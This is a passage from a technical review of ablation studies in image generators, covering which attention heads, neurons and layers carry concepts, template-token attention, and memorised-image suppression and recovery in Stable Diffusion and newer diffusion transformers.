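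Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring specificity in an experiment that suppressed five painters' styles one at a time, with 20 prompts for each. The average CLIP similarity between image and prompt fell from 26.50 to 23.08 for the suppressed painter, but only to 26.01 for the other four. The specificity is therefore 3.42 − 0.49 = 2.93. However, the safeguard selects words before it changes any attention, and it treats the other four styles as safe references, so the selectivity could come entirely from choosing the right words.

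### Outlining an object with one head

*HEADHUNTER* (2026), a preprint, provides a different kind of evidence that heads in FLUX.1-dev vary in how they handle an object. It uses the heads to outline objects in photographs, without ablating any. For each photograph, the method combines many heads to make a rough outline of an object, such as a dog, then picks the one head, out of 456 candidates, whose own outline best matches the rough one.

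On a standard set of photographs, the chosen head reached a mean IoU of 81.2%, compared with 76.9% for an average over all 24 heads. Averaging the heads can therefore blur a good outline, much as it did in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The chosen head varies from photograph to photograph, and the most frequent choice was chosen for only 2.2% of them. The benchmark has 20 kinds of object, so if each kind had one fixed head, at least one head would be chosen for 5% or more of the photographs. *HEADHUNTER* therefore gives no support to the idea of a single "dog head", although one head is often enough to outline a particular dog.

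### Autoregressive image models

Some image generators, such as Infinity, work autoregressively instead of removing noise in steps. Infinity first predicts a very coarse version of the image, a single token that stands for the whole picture, and then a series of finer versions, each based on those before it.

In *SACE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured attention to "nude" in Infinity-8B with the same prompt that Zhang and colleagues used for their sensitivity map. At the first scale, the attention weight averaged only 0.045 across all 1,120 cross-attention heads but reached about 0.8 in a small group of them. Given that average, at most 63 heads, or fewer than 6%, could have a weight that high.

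This looks like the concentration in FLUX, but it comes from one prompt and isn't an ablation, and Yang and colleagues don't list the individual heads. They later retrained the model to avoid nudity by changing its output at the first scale only, and the share of images that people judged to show nudity fell from 97.7% to 17.5%. That result is evidence about the stage at which the concept is fixed, but it doesn't identify the heads responsible.

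In *HACK++*, Qin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ablated heads in Infinity-8B and in VAR-d30, a model that generates a requested class of object without a written prompt. They studied attention among image tokens and sorted the heads into two types. In "contextual" heads, most tokens attend to the same few important tokens. In "structural" heads, each token attends mainly to nearby positions in the coarser versions of the image.

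They zeroed the output of equal numbers of contextual and structural heads, 15% of all heads in VAR-d30 and 30% in Infinity-8B. Without the contextual heads, the images lost details and often whole objects that the prompt asked for. Removing the structural heads distorted the subject's shape but left it recognisable. This has the form of a double dissociation between content and layout, and using equal numbers is a useful control. However, the results are sample images without scores, and each group of heads is far too large to show where the model handles any one concept.

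Li and colleagues also removed 50 heads from the smaller Infinity-2B, again choosing those that concentrate most on one token. The model's four scores fell by an average of 6.56%, more than in FLUX. They ran controls only on Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, where removing the 50 selected heads lowered scores by 2.36% and removing 50 random heads lowered them by 1.84%. Removing any 50 heads from Infinity could therefore have caused much of the drop. A closer counterpart to the FLUX test would mask "nude" in the few heads of Infinity-8B that give the word a weight near 0.8, and compare the result with masking it in a larger group of heads that gives it the same total attention.

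## FLUX.2 and Krea 2: heads that read template tokens

Zhang and colleagues masked a concept's word in the FLUX.1 heads that attended to it most. That approach assumes that the image gets the concept from that word. In several newer generators, image patches often attend more to a few fixed tokens that accompany every prompt than to the user's words. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies these tokens in FLUX.2, Krea-2-Turbo and mainly Qwen-Image-2512, a diffusion transformer with 1,440 heads across 60 blocks, 24 per block.

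They conclude that the heads attending most to the prompt's words have little effect on which object appears, and that the fixed template tokens help maintain the object's identity while the image forms. Their experiments support the first conclusion better than the second.

### Fixed text around every prompt

The CLIP and T5 encoders in earlier generators receive the prompt on its own. FLUX.2, Krea 2 and Qwen-Image use large language models that also process images and take input formatted as a conversation. The software therefore wraps each prompt in a chat template of a fixed instruction, markers for the start and end of each turn, and speaker labels. The generator receives the language model's vectors for some or all of these template tokens, along with the vectors for the prompt.

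Qwen-Image drops everything before the prompt and keeps the five tokens after it: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. Krea-2-Turbo uses the same template. FLUX.2 keeps its whole template of 33 tokens, most of which belong to an instruction about how to describe images.

Template tokens could pick up the prompt's meaning in two places, the language model and the generator. The language model processes text from left to right, so its vector for a token after the prompt can include information about the prompt, much as T5's vector for "circle" included information about "above" in the small transformers. In the generator, joint attention lets a template token take in information from the prompt or the image. FLUX.2's instruction comes before the prompt, so the language model gives the instruction's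 tokens the same vectors whatever the user writes, and any information about an apple in those tokens must come from the generator.

### Where the image patches attend

Li and colleagues summed the attention from image patches to the template tokens and to the prompt tokens, and averaged the totals over heads, blocks and denoising steps. The short English prompts in the table come from GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts that checks whether an image has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

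| Model and prompts | Prompt tokens (average) | Template tokens | Template's share of attention to text | Attention to one template token, relative to one prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512, "An apple" | 2 | 5 | 93% | 5.3 times |
| Qwen-Image-2512, short English prompts | 7.9 | 5 | 78% | 6.9 times |
| Qwen-Image-2512, Chinese prompts | 60.5 | 5 | 36% | 6.5 times |
| Qwen-Image-2512, long English prompts | 82.1 | 5 | 29% | 7.5 times |
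| FLUX.2, short English prompts | 8.1 | 33 | 92% | 3.3 times |
| Krea-2-Turbo, short English prompts | 7.9 | 5 | 67% | 3.1 times |

A single template token gets several times as much attention as a single prompt token in every row, but with long prompts, the prompt tokens together get more attention than the template tokens. Most attention goes to neither group. In Qwen-Image-2512, with short prompts, about 77% of the attention from image patches goes to other image patches.

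The token that the heads attend to most differs by model. In Qwen-Image it is the marker that closes the user's turn, and in Krea-2-Turbo it is the final line break. In FLUX.2 it is the word "that" from the instruction, which gets more attention than any other text token in a third of cases. The word's meaning is very unlikely to explain this.

Chat templates don't cause heads to concentrate on particular text tokens, since heads in FLUX.1 do this without a chat template. Binglei Li and colleagues found that one early text position received the most attention in 13% of FLUX.1's heads, and the last text position in another 6%. A template seems only to provide convenient tokens for a pattern that generators develop anyway. Wu and Summa's masking tests in Stable Diffusion 3 showed that a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting how well the image matches the prompt.

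### Little about the object at the start

The first experiment tested what the template tokens contain before they enter the generator. Li and colleagues kept the vectors for one prompt's words and replaced its template vectors with those from another prompt. The images still showed what the words described, with small changes to details that the prompt didn't specify.

They then averaged the template vectors over 100 prompts and used this average for 40 other prompts. Most images kept their object. A few showed the wrong object or the wrong number, and some turned into a portrait of a person, which is also what the model draws for an empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance largely corrected these failures. The language model's vectors for the template therefore carry a little information about the prompt, but the generator rarely depends on it.

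### Turning an apple into a banana

To find the heads that determine the object, Li and colleagues ran the generator on "An apple" and "A banana". They then copied heads from the banana run into the apple run, copying more in each round. They used a version of Qwen-Image-2512 trained to finish in two denoising steps, but ran only one step so that differences between steps couldn't affect the result.

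They ranked the heads by how much attention image patches give to the prompt tokens, and copied them in two orders:

- Starting with the heads that attend least to the prompt, the apple became a banana after about 18% of the 1,440 heads, or roughly 260.
- Starting with the heads that attend most to the prompt, the banana barely came through, and the image drifted towards the default portrait.

Other pairs of prompts gave the same pattern. For FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo, the paper shows a series of images and reports that they support the same conclusion, but its text doesn't give the number of heads for either model. The 18% figure therefore applies to only one model and one denoising step.

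The difference between the two orders is good evidence that attention to a word is a poor guide to which heads can transfer its meaning. Ranking heads by their output might work better. *HeadRouter* (2024), which presents an image-editing method for joint-attention models, does something similar. It compares heads' outputs across pairs of prompts with different meanings and reports that particular kinds of meaning correlate with particular heads.

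The swap doesn't show that the transferred meaning was in the template tokens. A head can rank low for attention to the prompt because its image patches attend either to the template or to one another. For each copied head, the apple run used the banana run's queries, keys and values for every token, including the image patches, so the head's output contained nothing from the apple run. This is activation patching of whole heads, and it also transfers whatever the image patches already contained about the banana. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) edits images by modifying the image tokens' projections, which suggests that these have a lot of influence by themselves.

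In a further experiment, Li and colleagues copied the queries, keys and values for one group of tokens at a time, in all heads, adding more blocks at each round. Copying the template tokens changed the image drastically after only a fraction of the blocks. Copying the prompt tokens left the apple almost unchanged until they had copied them in nearly every block. Neither group produced a banana, even when they copied all the blocks. The image only moved towards the default portrait.

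The template tokens therefore seem to matter for keeping the apple, but copying the banana's template tokens isn't enough to produce a banana. Li and colleagues accept that the prompt tokens, and particularly the image tokens, hold part of the object's meaning, so the template is at most one of several stores of the object's identity.

They also call the heads that attend most to the prompt "causally inert", because copying them didn't transfer the banana. This is too strong, since copying them did change the image, pulling it away from the apple and towards a portrait. A failed transfer is also weak evidence that a head has no function. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports attention heads in language models that were necessary for a task but didn't cleanly transfer their computation from one prompt to another.

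### How the template tokens pick up the object

If the template tokens start with almost no information about the apple, they must get it from elsewhere. Li and colleagues masked the template tokens' attention to either the prompt tokens or the image tokens, starting with the first block and adding one block at a time. The apple still appeared when they masked the prompt tokens. When they masked the image tokens, the apple still appeared with only the first block masked, but disappeared once the mask covered the first two.

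They infer that the image patches take in "apple" from the prompt in the first block, and that the template tokens take it from the image patches in the second. This would let later blocks get the object's identity from the template tokens.

The second mask is more severe than the first, because it blocks every image patch, while the first blocks only the two prompt tokens in "An apple". With the image masked, a template token can attend only to the prompt and the template, and its new vector may be unlike any that later blocks received in training. The apple might disappear because of this damage rather than because the template lost information about the apple. A milder test would let the template tokens attend to image patches from the banana run instead, and show whether a banana then appears.

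The timing is also puzzling. Image patches barely attend to the template tokens in the first block, and this attention doesn't reach half its later level until block 11. So if the template stores the apple from the second block on, the image patches make little use of it for some time. It isn't obvious why the template tokens couldn't catch up in blocks 3 to 10, when the image was available to them again.

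Still, there is some reason to expect the prompt's meaning to move out of the prompt tokens. *Prompt Reinjection* probed the text vectors in Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 and found that they gradually lose the prompt's meaning in deeper blocks. If the same happens in Qwen-Image-2512, late blocks have to get information about the object from elsewhere. The template tokens and the image patches could both provide it.

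### Silencing heads

Silencing is the simplest of the interventions and the only one scored on a full benchmark. Li and colleagues removed the outputs of the heads that attend most to the prompt tokens, then measured GenEval accuracy and scored the images with HPSv3, a model trained to predict which images people prefer.

Silencing 216 heads lowered accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.8%. Accuracy was 74.7% with 360 heads silenced, a quarter of the total, and 74.0% with 400. The preference score fell faster, from 9.56 for the intact model to 8.76 with 360 heads silenced and 8.44 with 400. The images usually kept the right objects, but their quality gradually declined.

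They also silenced 288 heads chosen in three different ways:

| Heads silenced | GenEval accuracy | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 9.56 |
| 288 that attend most to the prompt | 75.5% | 9.29 |
| 288 that attend most to the template | 69.6% | 8.03 |
| 288 at random | 51.3% | 4.86 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that strong attention to the prompt doesn't make a head important. Accuracy falls by 0.6 points, compared with 24.8 for random heads. The paper gives only one figure for random heads, and testing several random sets would strengthen the comparison, but such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

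The third row counts against the idea that template-reading heads are the main carriers of the object. Silencing them did more harm than silencing the prompt-reading heads, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but much less than silencing random heads. The heads whose loss does the most harm must therefore mostly belong to neither group.

However, the silencing started only after the first 20% of the denoising steps, because Li and colleagues found the early steps more sensitive and think they determine the object's identity. On a 50-step schedule, all 1,440 heads would work normally for the first ten steps. The prompt-reading heads could therefore be needed only until an apple begins to form. Silencing them from the first step would test this, and would also be a fairer comparison with the FLUX.1 demonstration, in which masking "nude" in 5% of heads removed the nudity.

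### Rendering heads

Li and colleagues distinguish identity-carrying heads, which they call semantic or register heads, from rendering heads, though they add that a few heads do some of both. In a rendering head, image patches attend almost entirely to other image patches. Silencing even a small fraction of these heads broke the image into patches that didn't fit together. The evidence is a set of sample images, with no scores.

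Random silencing probably did so much damage because it included rendering heads. A random fifth of all heads contains, on average, a fifth of the rendering heads, whereas selecting heads by their attention to the prompt or the template tends to leave rendering heads out. Silencing random heads while sparing the rendering heads would test this.

A rendering head is necessary for the image but need not carry any concept. Ablating some of these heads would lower the score for "apple", but also for anything else in the picture.

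Li and colleagues claim that rendering heads hold no information about the object, but the mosaic doesn't show this either. A ruined image loses its apple whether or not the silenced heads held information about apples. Copying only the rendering heads from the banana run would be more informative. They attend little to the prompt, so the original swap probably copied many of them early, and some of the banana may have come from them.

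### Early, middle and late blocks

The swap also suggested that heads at different depths do different things. Li and colleagues took the 270 heads that attend least to the prompt, roughly the number needed to produce the banana, and copied only those in the early, middle or late blocks. The shares in the table are calculated from 24 heads per block.

| Blocks | Heads copied | Share of all heads in those blocks | Result |
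|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 89 | 37% | The fruit changed cleanly, in both directions |
| 11–50 | 96 | 10% | Almost no change |
| 51–60 | 85 | 35% | The fruit changed, with some distortion |

They interpret this as early blocks fixing the object's identity, middle blocks carrying it forward and late blocks refining it. The 89 early heads, 6% of the total, were sufficient by themselves, so 18% of heads was not the minimum.

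The evidence for the other two stages is weaker. The swap replaced about one head in ten in the middle blocks, but more than one in three at either end, so the unchanged heads in each middle block may have outweighed the copied ones. By the last ten blocks, the image is nearly finished, particularly in a run with only one denoising step. Heads copied there may paste in parts of a finished banana rather than refine its identity. Copying the same share of heads in every group of blocks would make the comparison fairer.

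Depth could also explain part of the original contrast between the two orders. The heads that attend least to the prompt are about twice as common in the first ten blocks as they would be if spread evenly, so copying them first reaches the early blocks sooner. If nearly any 89 early heads can change the fruit, the result depends more on depth than on what the heads attend to. Copying 89 early heads that attend strongly to the prompt would distinguish the two explanations.

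### Open questions and later work

Li and colleagues describe their study as mainly analytical and their rule for silencing heads as a naive first use of the analysis. They leave open why template tokens take on this role. Attention to the template rises slowly over the first blocks, which suggests to them that the generator learns the role in training. If unusual input vectors were the cause, the template would probably attract attention from the first block.

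No other group appears to have repeated the apple-to-banana swap. The closest later work is an October 2026 study by Binglei Li and colleagues, who added empty tokens to image generators to absorb excess attention. In several configurations, the models' scores stayed the same or improved slightly. This fits the idea that generators can use spare tokens, but the study didn't test whether the added tokens come to hold an object's identity.

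## Memorised images and dominant concepts: ablating one, two and three heads

The apple-to-banana swaps copied dozens or hundreds of heads at once, so they can't show what any single head does. Jeong and Lee ablated heads in Stable Diffusion one, two and three at a time, and compared two kinds of failure. In memorisation, a prompt makes the model reproduce a training image. In dominance, one concept keeps another from appearing. For example, the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" usually produces the castle without a coaster.

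They conclude that memorisation depends on a few particular heads, whereas dominance comes from many heads acting together. Their results show that ablating a head disrupts memorisation more easily than dominance. But something can be easy to disrupt without depending on only a few heads, and their design doesn't separate the two well.

### Scoring a missing coaster

The dominance score combines the vision-language model's five yes-or-no answers about each concept. If $C_1$ is the number of yeses for the dominant concept and $C_2$ the number for the other one, the score is

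$$D=100\times\frac{C_1\,(5-C_2)}{25}.$$

A picture with an obvious castle and no trace of a coaster gets 5 yeses for the castle and 0 for the coaster, and scores 100. Jeong and Lee count a score of 36 or more as dominance. A picture with 3 yeses for the castle and 2 for the coaster would score 36.

Their benchmark has 300 prompts taken from captions in LAION, the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Each prompt pairs an everyday object with an artist, a landmark or a fictional character. A prompt qualified if Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed dominance for at least 7 of 10 seeds.

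Jeong and Lee trace dominance to how alike the training pictures of a concept are. Photographs of a famous castle nearly all show the same building, while coasters vary a lot. When they fine-tuned the models on 120 pictures of a castle, a mountain or an arena, the new concept tended to dominate more if the pictures were more alike, and this trend was statistically significant in five of six tests. Dominance may therefore be a milder effect related to memorisation. On a measure that other researchers use to detect memorised prompts, the dominance prompts score between memorised and ordinary ones.

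After each ablation, Jeong and Lee assign the new image to one of three outcomes. The table gives the rules from the first version of their paper. SSCD is a similarity score from a network trained to detect copied images, and LPIPS measures how different two images look.

| Outcome | Memorised prompt | Dominance prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigated | SSCD below 0.5 and LPIPS above 0.6 | Score below 36 and LPIPS above 0.5 |
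| Unchanged | SSCD at least 0.5, or LPIPS at most 0.6 | Score at least 36, or LPIPS at most 0.5 |
| Degraded | Badly corrupted or incoherent image | Badly corrupted or incoherent image |

The thresholds in the first two rows cover every possible image, so a degraded image also meets one of those two rules, probably the one for "mitigated" in most cases. The number of successes therefore depends on how reliably the degraded images are identified.

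The dominance score also gives odd results for some pictures. A picture with 5 yeses for the castle and 3 for the coaster scores 40 and counts as unchanged, although both are probably visible. A picture with 1 yes for the castle and none for the coaster scores 20 and would count as mitigated unless someone judged it degraded. Requiring at least 3 yeses for each concept would avoid both problems.

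### One head at a time

Jeong and Lee ablate a head by shrinking its logits almost to zero, which flattens its attention but doesn't remove its output. They ablate each cross-attention head in turn and count a prompt as mitigated if at least one of these ablations works.

| Failure | Model | Prompts that some head mitigated |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 388 of 500 (77.6%) |
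| Dominance | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 136 of 300 (45.3%) |
| Dominance | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 36 of 300 (12.0%) |

These figures come from the revised paper, which ablates the head throughout denoising. The first version ablated it only at the first of 50 steps, with almost the same results (392 memorised prompts and 145 dominance prompts mitigated). If nothing else important changed between versions, most of the effect comes from the first step. This would be consistent with the earlier observation that the first steps determine a picture's structure.

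Weaker dominance explains only part of the low figure for Stable Diffusion 2.1. In that model, 210 of the benchmark prompts (70%) had an average score of 36 or more. Even if all 36 successes came from those prompts, the success rate would be only 17%.

The heads that worked were mostly in layers 1 to 6, where the U-Net reduces the image's resolution. In the first version's results, at least one head in layer 6 worked for 66% of memorised prompts, and at least one in layer 3 worked for 22% of dominance prompts. If the successes had been spread evenly and independently over 16 layers, each layer would have reached about 9% for memorisation and 4% for dominance. The actual rates were about seven times as high for memorisation and between five and six times as high for dominance. Both failures are therefore concentrated in particular layers, and they differ much less than "local" and "distributed"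 suggest.

Ablation works in different layers from those where attention points most clearly to the dominant concept. For 249 of the 300 dominance prompts, the dominant concept's word received the most attention in layers 8 to 10 at the first step, but ablating single heads in those layers had little effect. Jeong and Lee also tried directly increasing attention to the weaker concept's word and reducing attention to the dominant concept's word during the early steps. This lowered the average dominance score only from 80.1 to 74.8. As with the heads that read the prompt in Qwen-Image-2512, strong attention did not reliably predict what an ablation would change.

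### How often would some head work by chance?

With 128 heads to try, a prompt has 128 chances to count as a success. Suppose each ablation has the same probability $q$ of working, independently of the others. The probability that at least one works is

$$P=1-(1-q)^{128}.$$

A $q$ of about 0.5% is enough to give 45%, and a $q$ of about 1.2% gives 78%. A small difference in how often an ablation works could therefore explain the gap between memorisation and dominance, without any special heads in either case.

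This calculation is only an illustration, because the heads don't act independently and the concentration of successes in a few layers shows that $q$ isn't the same for all of them. But it does show that the any-head figure can't measure how local a failure is, since a memorised prompt with one effective head counts the same as a prompt with 20. To compare the two failures, one would want to know how many heads work for each prompt and whether the same heads work again with new seeds.

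A random-perturbation control would show how much of the result is due to chance. For each prompt, the experimenter would add a random vector to the output of each of the 128 heads in turn, matching the size of the change that ablating that head causes. If at least one random change worked for 40% of dominance prompts, the observed 45% would be almost no evidence about particular heads. If the figure were 5%, most of the successes would be real effects of the ablated heads. Jeong and Lee don't report such a control.

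Chance should remove dominance more often than exact copying. A prompt could qualify for the benchmark even if three of its ten seeds showed no dominance, so a disturbance that acts like a new seed might often bring back the coaster. A prompt that reproduces one training image from nearly every seed gives no such opportunity. Memorisation still had the higher success rate, which counts in favour of Jeong and Lee. However, most memorised prompts probably don't produce exact copies.

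### Two and three heads

In the first version, Jeong and Lee ablated each head that had worked alone together with another head from the same layer. About 80% of the pairs still mitigated memorisation, compared with about 60% for dominance. They suggest that other heads compensate when dominance is distributed. This explanation is hard to follow, because ablating a second head leaves fewer heads to compensate. If ablating the second head as well makes the castle dominate again, that head may have been helping to draw the coaster.

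The revised version ablates random pairs and triples of heads, again from within one layer. For memorised images, ablating larger groups moved images from "unchanged" to "mitigated". For dominant concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, it produced few extra successes and more degraded images. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, most images stayed unchanged regardless of group size.

A success rate that rises with the number of heads ablated doesn't by itself show that memorisation is local. If ablating one particular head in an eight-head layer is enough, a random single head, pair or triple will include it 12.5%, 25% or 37.5% of the time. If two particular heads must both be ablated, the figures are 0%, 3.6% and 10.7%. The success rate rises with group size in both cases, and would also rise if every head contributed a little, but the size of the increase could help distinguish these cases.

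The results for dominance are weaker evidence still. The degraded images don't show whether a coaster would have appeared if the images had stayed intact. The test could also miss a small group of heads responsible for dominance if the group is spread over several layers. The two-layer circuits in small transformers show that such groups can exist. Layers 1 to 6 of Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain 168 pairs of heads from the same layer, about 2% of all possible pairs in the model. Same-layer triples in those layers make up about 0.1% of all possible triples. Jeong and Lee can mainly rule out that dominance usually depends on two or three heads in the same early layer.

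Their supplement includes three robustness checks:

- They repeated the test with ablation limited to the first part of denoising, from step 50 to step 40 (the steps count down). The contrast between memorisation and dominance stayed much the same.
- They varied the factor that shrinks the logits from 0.00001 to 0.1, on 20 dominance cases in layers 3 and 4 of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of mitigated images stayed between 28.1% and 28.8%.
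- They sorted the existing images again under 90 settings of the thresholds and other options. The layer with the strongest effect was among the first six in 78 of them.

The first check is the most useful because it bears directly on the contrast between the two failures. The second covers less than its range of factors suggests. Even a factor of 0.1 makes the differences between a head's logits ten times smaller, which probably leaves its attention nearly flat. It therefore doesn't show what removing the head's output would do. The third check supports the importance of early layers for both failures, but it doesn't support the claim that one failure is local and the other distributed.

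### Tracing a copied picture to a few neurons

Jeong and Lee support their view of memorisation by citing *Finding NeMo* (2024), in which Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues traced memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to individual neurons. A neuron here is one entry in the value vectors that a cross-attention layer computes from the prompt. Each neuron is a small part of a single head.

For each memorised prompt, the search has three steps:

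1. Run one denoising step from ten different seeds and measure how similar the results are. A memorised prompt pushes every seed towards the same picture, so the similarity is high.
2. Switch off the neurons whose activity is most unusual for this prompt, and keep adding more until the similarity falls to a normal level.
3. Switch neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one. If the similarity stays low without a neuron being switched off, drop that neuron from the list.

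For prompts that reproduce a training image almost exactly, the median list had 4 neurons. Five or fewer neurons were enough for two-thirds of these prompts, and a single neuron was enough for 28 of them. Two neurons in the first layer, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, together accounted for 17% of these copies.

Switching off the listed neurons lowered the median SSCD similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. Hintersdorf and colleagues also used different seeds for the search and the evaluation, so a lucky choice of neurons can't explain the result. Their evidence that particular components matter is therefore stronger than the evidence from the head ablations.

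The lists show how few neurons must be switched off, but far more can take part. Without the third step, the median list for exact copies had 26.5 neurons instead of 4. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe the neurons as triggering the copy, while other parts of the U-Net, such as its convolutional layers, carry it out.

### Exact copies and templates

Many memorised prompts reproduce only part of a training image, such as its layout or background, and vary the rest. Prompts for phone cases, for example, may give the same case with different patterns. Researchers call this template memorisation, and they call exact copying verbatim memorisation. The neuron search found that template memorisation was spread over more neurons than verbatim memorisation. The median was 21 neurons per prompt, and about a third of the prompts needed 50 or more. For a few prompts, switching off over 100 neurons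 still didn't remove the copied content.

The distinction affects how to read Jeong and Lee's 77.6%. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) divides the standard set of 500 memorised prompts into 112 verbatim and 388 template prompts. Jeong and Lee probably used the same set. Before any intervention, images from the template prompts have an average SSCD similarity of only about 0.17 to their training images, because the parts that vary lower the score.

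If Jeong and Lee compared their images with the training images, most template prompts met the SSCD threshold of 0.5 before they ablated any heads. Ablating a head then only had to change the image enough to raise LPIPS above 0.6. If they compared each image with the one from the intact model, a big enough change would meet both thresholds, even if the copied layout remained. Either way, success is easier than for dominant concepts, where the score must also fall below 36.

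The number of mitigated prompts, 388, is the same as the number of template prompts. This is probably a coincidence, since the first version had 392, but it would be easy to check. The claim that ablating a single head can stop exact copying needs testing, and reporting the success rate for the 112 verbatim prompts alone would test it.

### Bringing the copied picture back

Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that memorisation isn't local. They include all five researchers who wrote *Finding NeMo*, so the paper partly revises their own claim. They started from two models in which memorised images seemed to be gone. One had lost the neurons that *Finding NeMo* identifies, and the other had lost the 1% of weights that a method called Wanda selected in certain feed-forward layers.

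They then searched for another input that would reproduce the memorised image. They started from the original prompt's vectors and adjusted them over 50 steps, with fresh noise at each step, to reduce the model's error in denoising that image. The resulting vectors needn't correspond to any words. An image counts as recovered if at least one of ten generations has an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the original.

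| Stable Diffusion 1.4, verbatim prompts | Original prompt | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo neurons removed | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda weights removed | 0% | 72% |

After the NeMo neurons were removed, a single search step recovered 73% of the images. Results for Stable Diffusion 2.0 were similar, with 100% recovered after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether a strong enough search could make the model draw anything, and found that it could. After 1,000 steps, they could reproduce all of 100 ordinary photographs that the model had not memorised. But after 50 steps, at most 2% of non-memorised images passed the threshold, and copying them reliably took about 500 steps. The memorised pictures must therefore still have left a strong trace in the pruned models. The difference is one of degree, though, since 150 steps were enough for 25% of non-memorised images.

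They also looked for locality in three places:

- For one memorised image, they ran the search from 100 random starting points. Every run recovered the image, and the final vectors were even more scattered than the starting ones.
- They compared the model's internal activity for these 100 inputs. It varied about as much as it did between prompts for 100 different memorised images.
- They ran both removal methods on each input and compared the chosen neurons or weights. The overlap was about as low as it was between different images.

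The second finding is less independent of the first than it looks. The neurons in *Finding NeMo* come from value layers, which multiply the prompt's vectors by a fixed matrix, so scattered inputs will usually produce scattered activity there, whatever the rest of the network does with it. Activity in the feed-forward layers that Wanda uses also depends on the image, so those layers provide a better test. It varied slightly less for the 100 inputs, but still varied widely.

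The third finding has a similar complication. For NeMo, the overlap was above 0.8 in most layers, but Kowalczuk and colleagues count a layer as agreeing perfectly if the method selects nothing in it. NeMo selected nothing for any verbatim prompt in three of the seven layers. In the first layer, where it found most of its neurons, the overlap was about 0.6.

Their remedy provides the most practical evidence. They repeatedly searched for inputs that recovered each image and trained the whole network to draw something similar but not identical instead. After five passes through the training data, the search recovered only 2% of the images, with no loss of general image quality. Training only a small set of added weights didn't work. This favours the view that memorised images are distributed across the network, although a small adjustment can also fail to remove something that has a definite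 location.

### What was local in the first place

The two neuron studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that a memorised prompt often depends on a few neurons to produce its image. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that other inputs can still produce the image after those neurons are ablated. Both findings can be true if the ablation blocks one route to the image but preserves most of the information needed to draw it.

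There may be few ordinary prompts that can recover the images after pruning. Kowalczuk and colleagues also searched for such prompts, made of normal text tokens, using an attack designed to recover deleted concepts, and found none. The pruning may therefore work well for a service that accepts only written prompts, but it gives much less protection if people can download the model and feed it arbitrary vectors.

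Neither study ablates heads, but the same distinction applies to Jeong and Lee's results, which come only from the original prompts. The cases where ablating one head succeeded may show where a prompt's route to a memorised picture can be interrupted, but they can't show that the picture is stored in that head.

No direct reply to Kowalczuk and colleagues appears to have been published, but two later papers return to attention heads and reach different conclusions. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) identifies the U-Net's middle and downsampling blocks as the most important for memorisation, then ranks their heads by how strongly and narrowly they attend to a trigger token, such as the marker at the end of the prompt. Weakening selected heads did not reliably prevent verbatim copying, and weakening all the heads in the chosen blocks worked better.

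This is the opposite of the pattern expected from the neuron search, in which verbatim copies depended on fewer neurons than templates did. The way the heads were ranked may explain the difference. A head can attend strongly to the end marker without containing the few value neurons that trigger the copy, and those neurons may be in heads with weaker attention. Ranking heads by the NeMo neurons they contain would test this.

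*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) supports the view that memorisation is localised. It finds that memorised images tend to activate a few heads much more strongly than the rest, and it reduces copying by suppressing those heads. The method selects the heads during denoising, so they can differ between images. Researchers could test whether these heads store the image or only the prompt's usual route to it by suppressing them and then running the 50-step search of Kowalczuk and colleagues.

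## Layers and individual weights as the unit of ablation

The head is one possible unit of ablation. The work on memorised images switched off single neurons inside heads, and other researchers alter whole layers or set individual weights to zero. The choice of unit affects where a concept appears to be located. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, tests on layers traced painting styles to two adjacent cross-attention layers, whereas a test on individual weights got its cleanest results for objects when the weights were outside the attention layers.

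### Restoring one layer at a time

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing from language models to Stable Diffusion. It is a form of activation patching that repairs a spoiled run:

1. Run a prompt such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh" and save the activity of every layer.
2. Add random noise to the vector for "Van Gogh" and run the model again, which destroys the style.
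3. Repeat the spoiled run, but copy in one layer's saved activity at every denoising step. If the style returns, the layer counts as causal for it.

They did this for 70 layers of the U-Net and four kinds of concept: objects, styles, colours and actions. Causal layers were spread across the network, most densely in the half that brings the image back to full resolution. The first self-attention layer restored only styles, and the middle cross-attention layer restored only actions. Most cross-attention layers restored nothing. In the text encoder, a single layer restored all four.

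Causal tracing can overstate a layer's role. The saved activity of a late U-Net layer includes much of the intact picture, so copying it may bring back Van Gogh's brushwork even if that layer did nothing to produce it. When Basu and colleagues added noise to the whole prompt instead of one name, some single layers still restored something close to the original image, apparently because their saved activity contains the whole picture and not just its style.

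### Giving a few layers a different prompt

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) gave a few adjacent cross-attention layers the prompt "a painting" while the rest still received the original prompt, which named Van Gogh. They then measured how far the image's CLIP similarity to the original prompt fell. They tried every group of $m$ adjacent layers to find the smallest $m$ that removes the concept. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, the replacement prompt names a different person, and the score should rise.

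| Model | Style starts at layer | Objects start at layer | Facts start at layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
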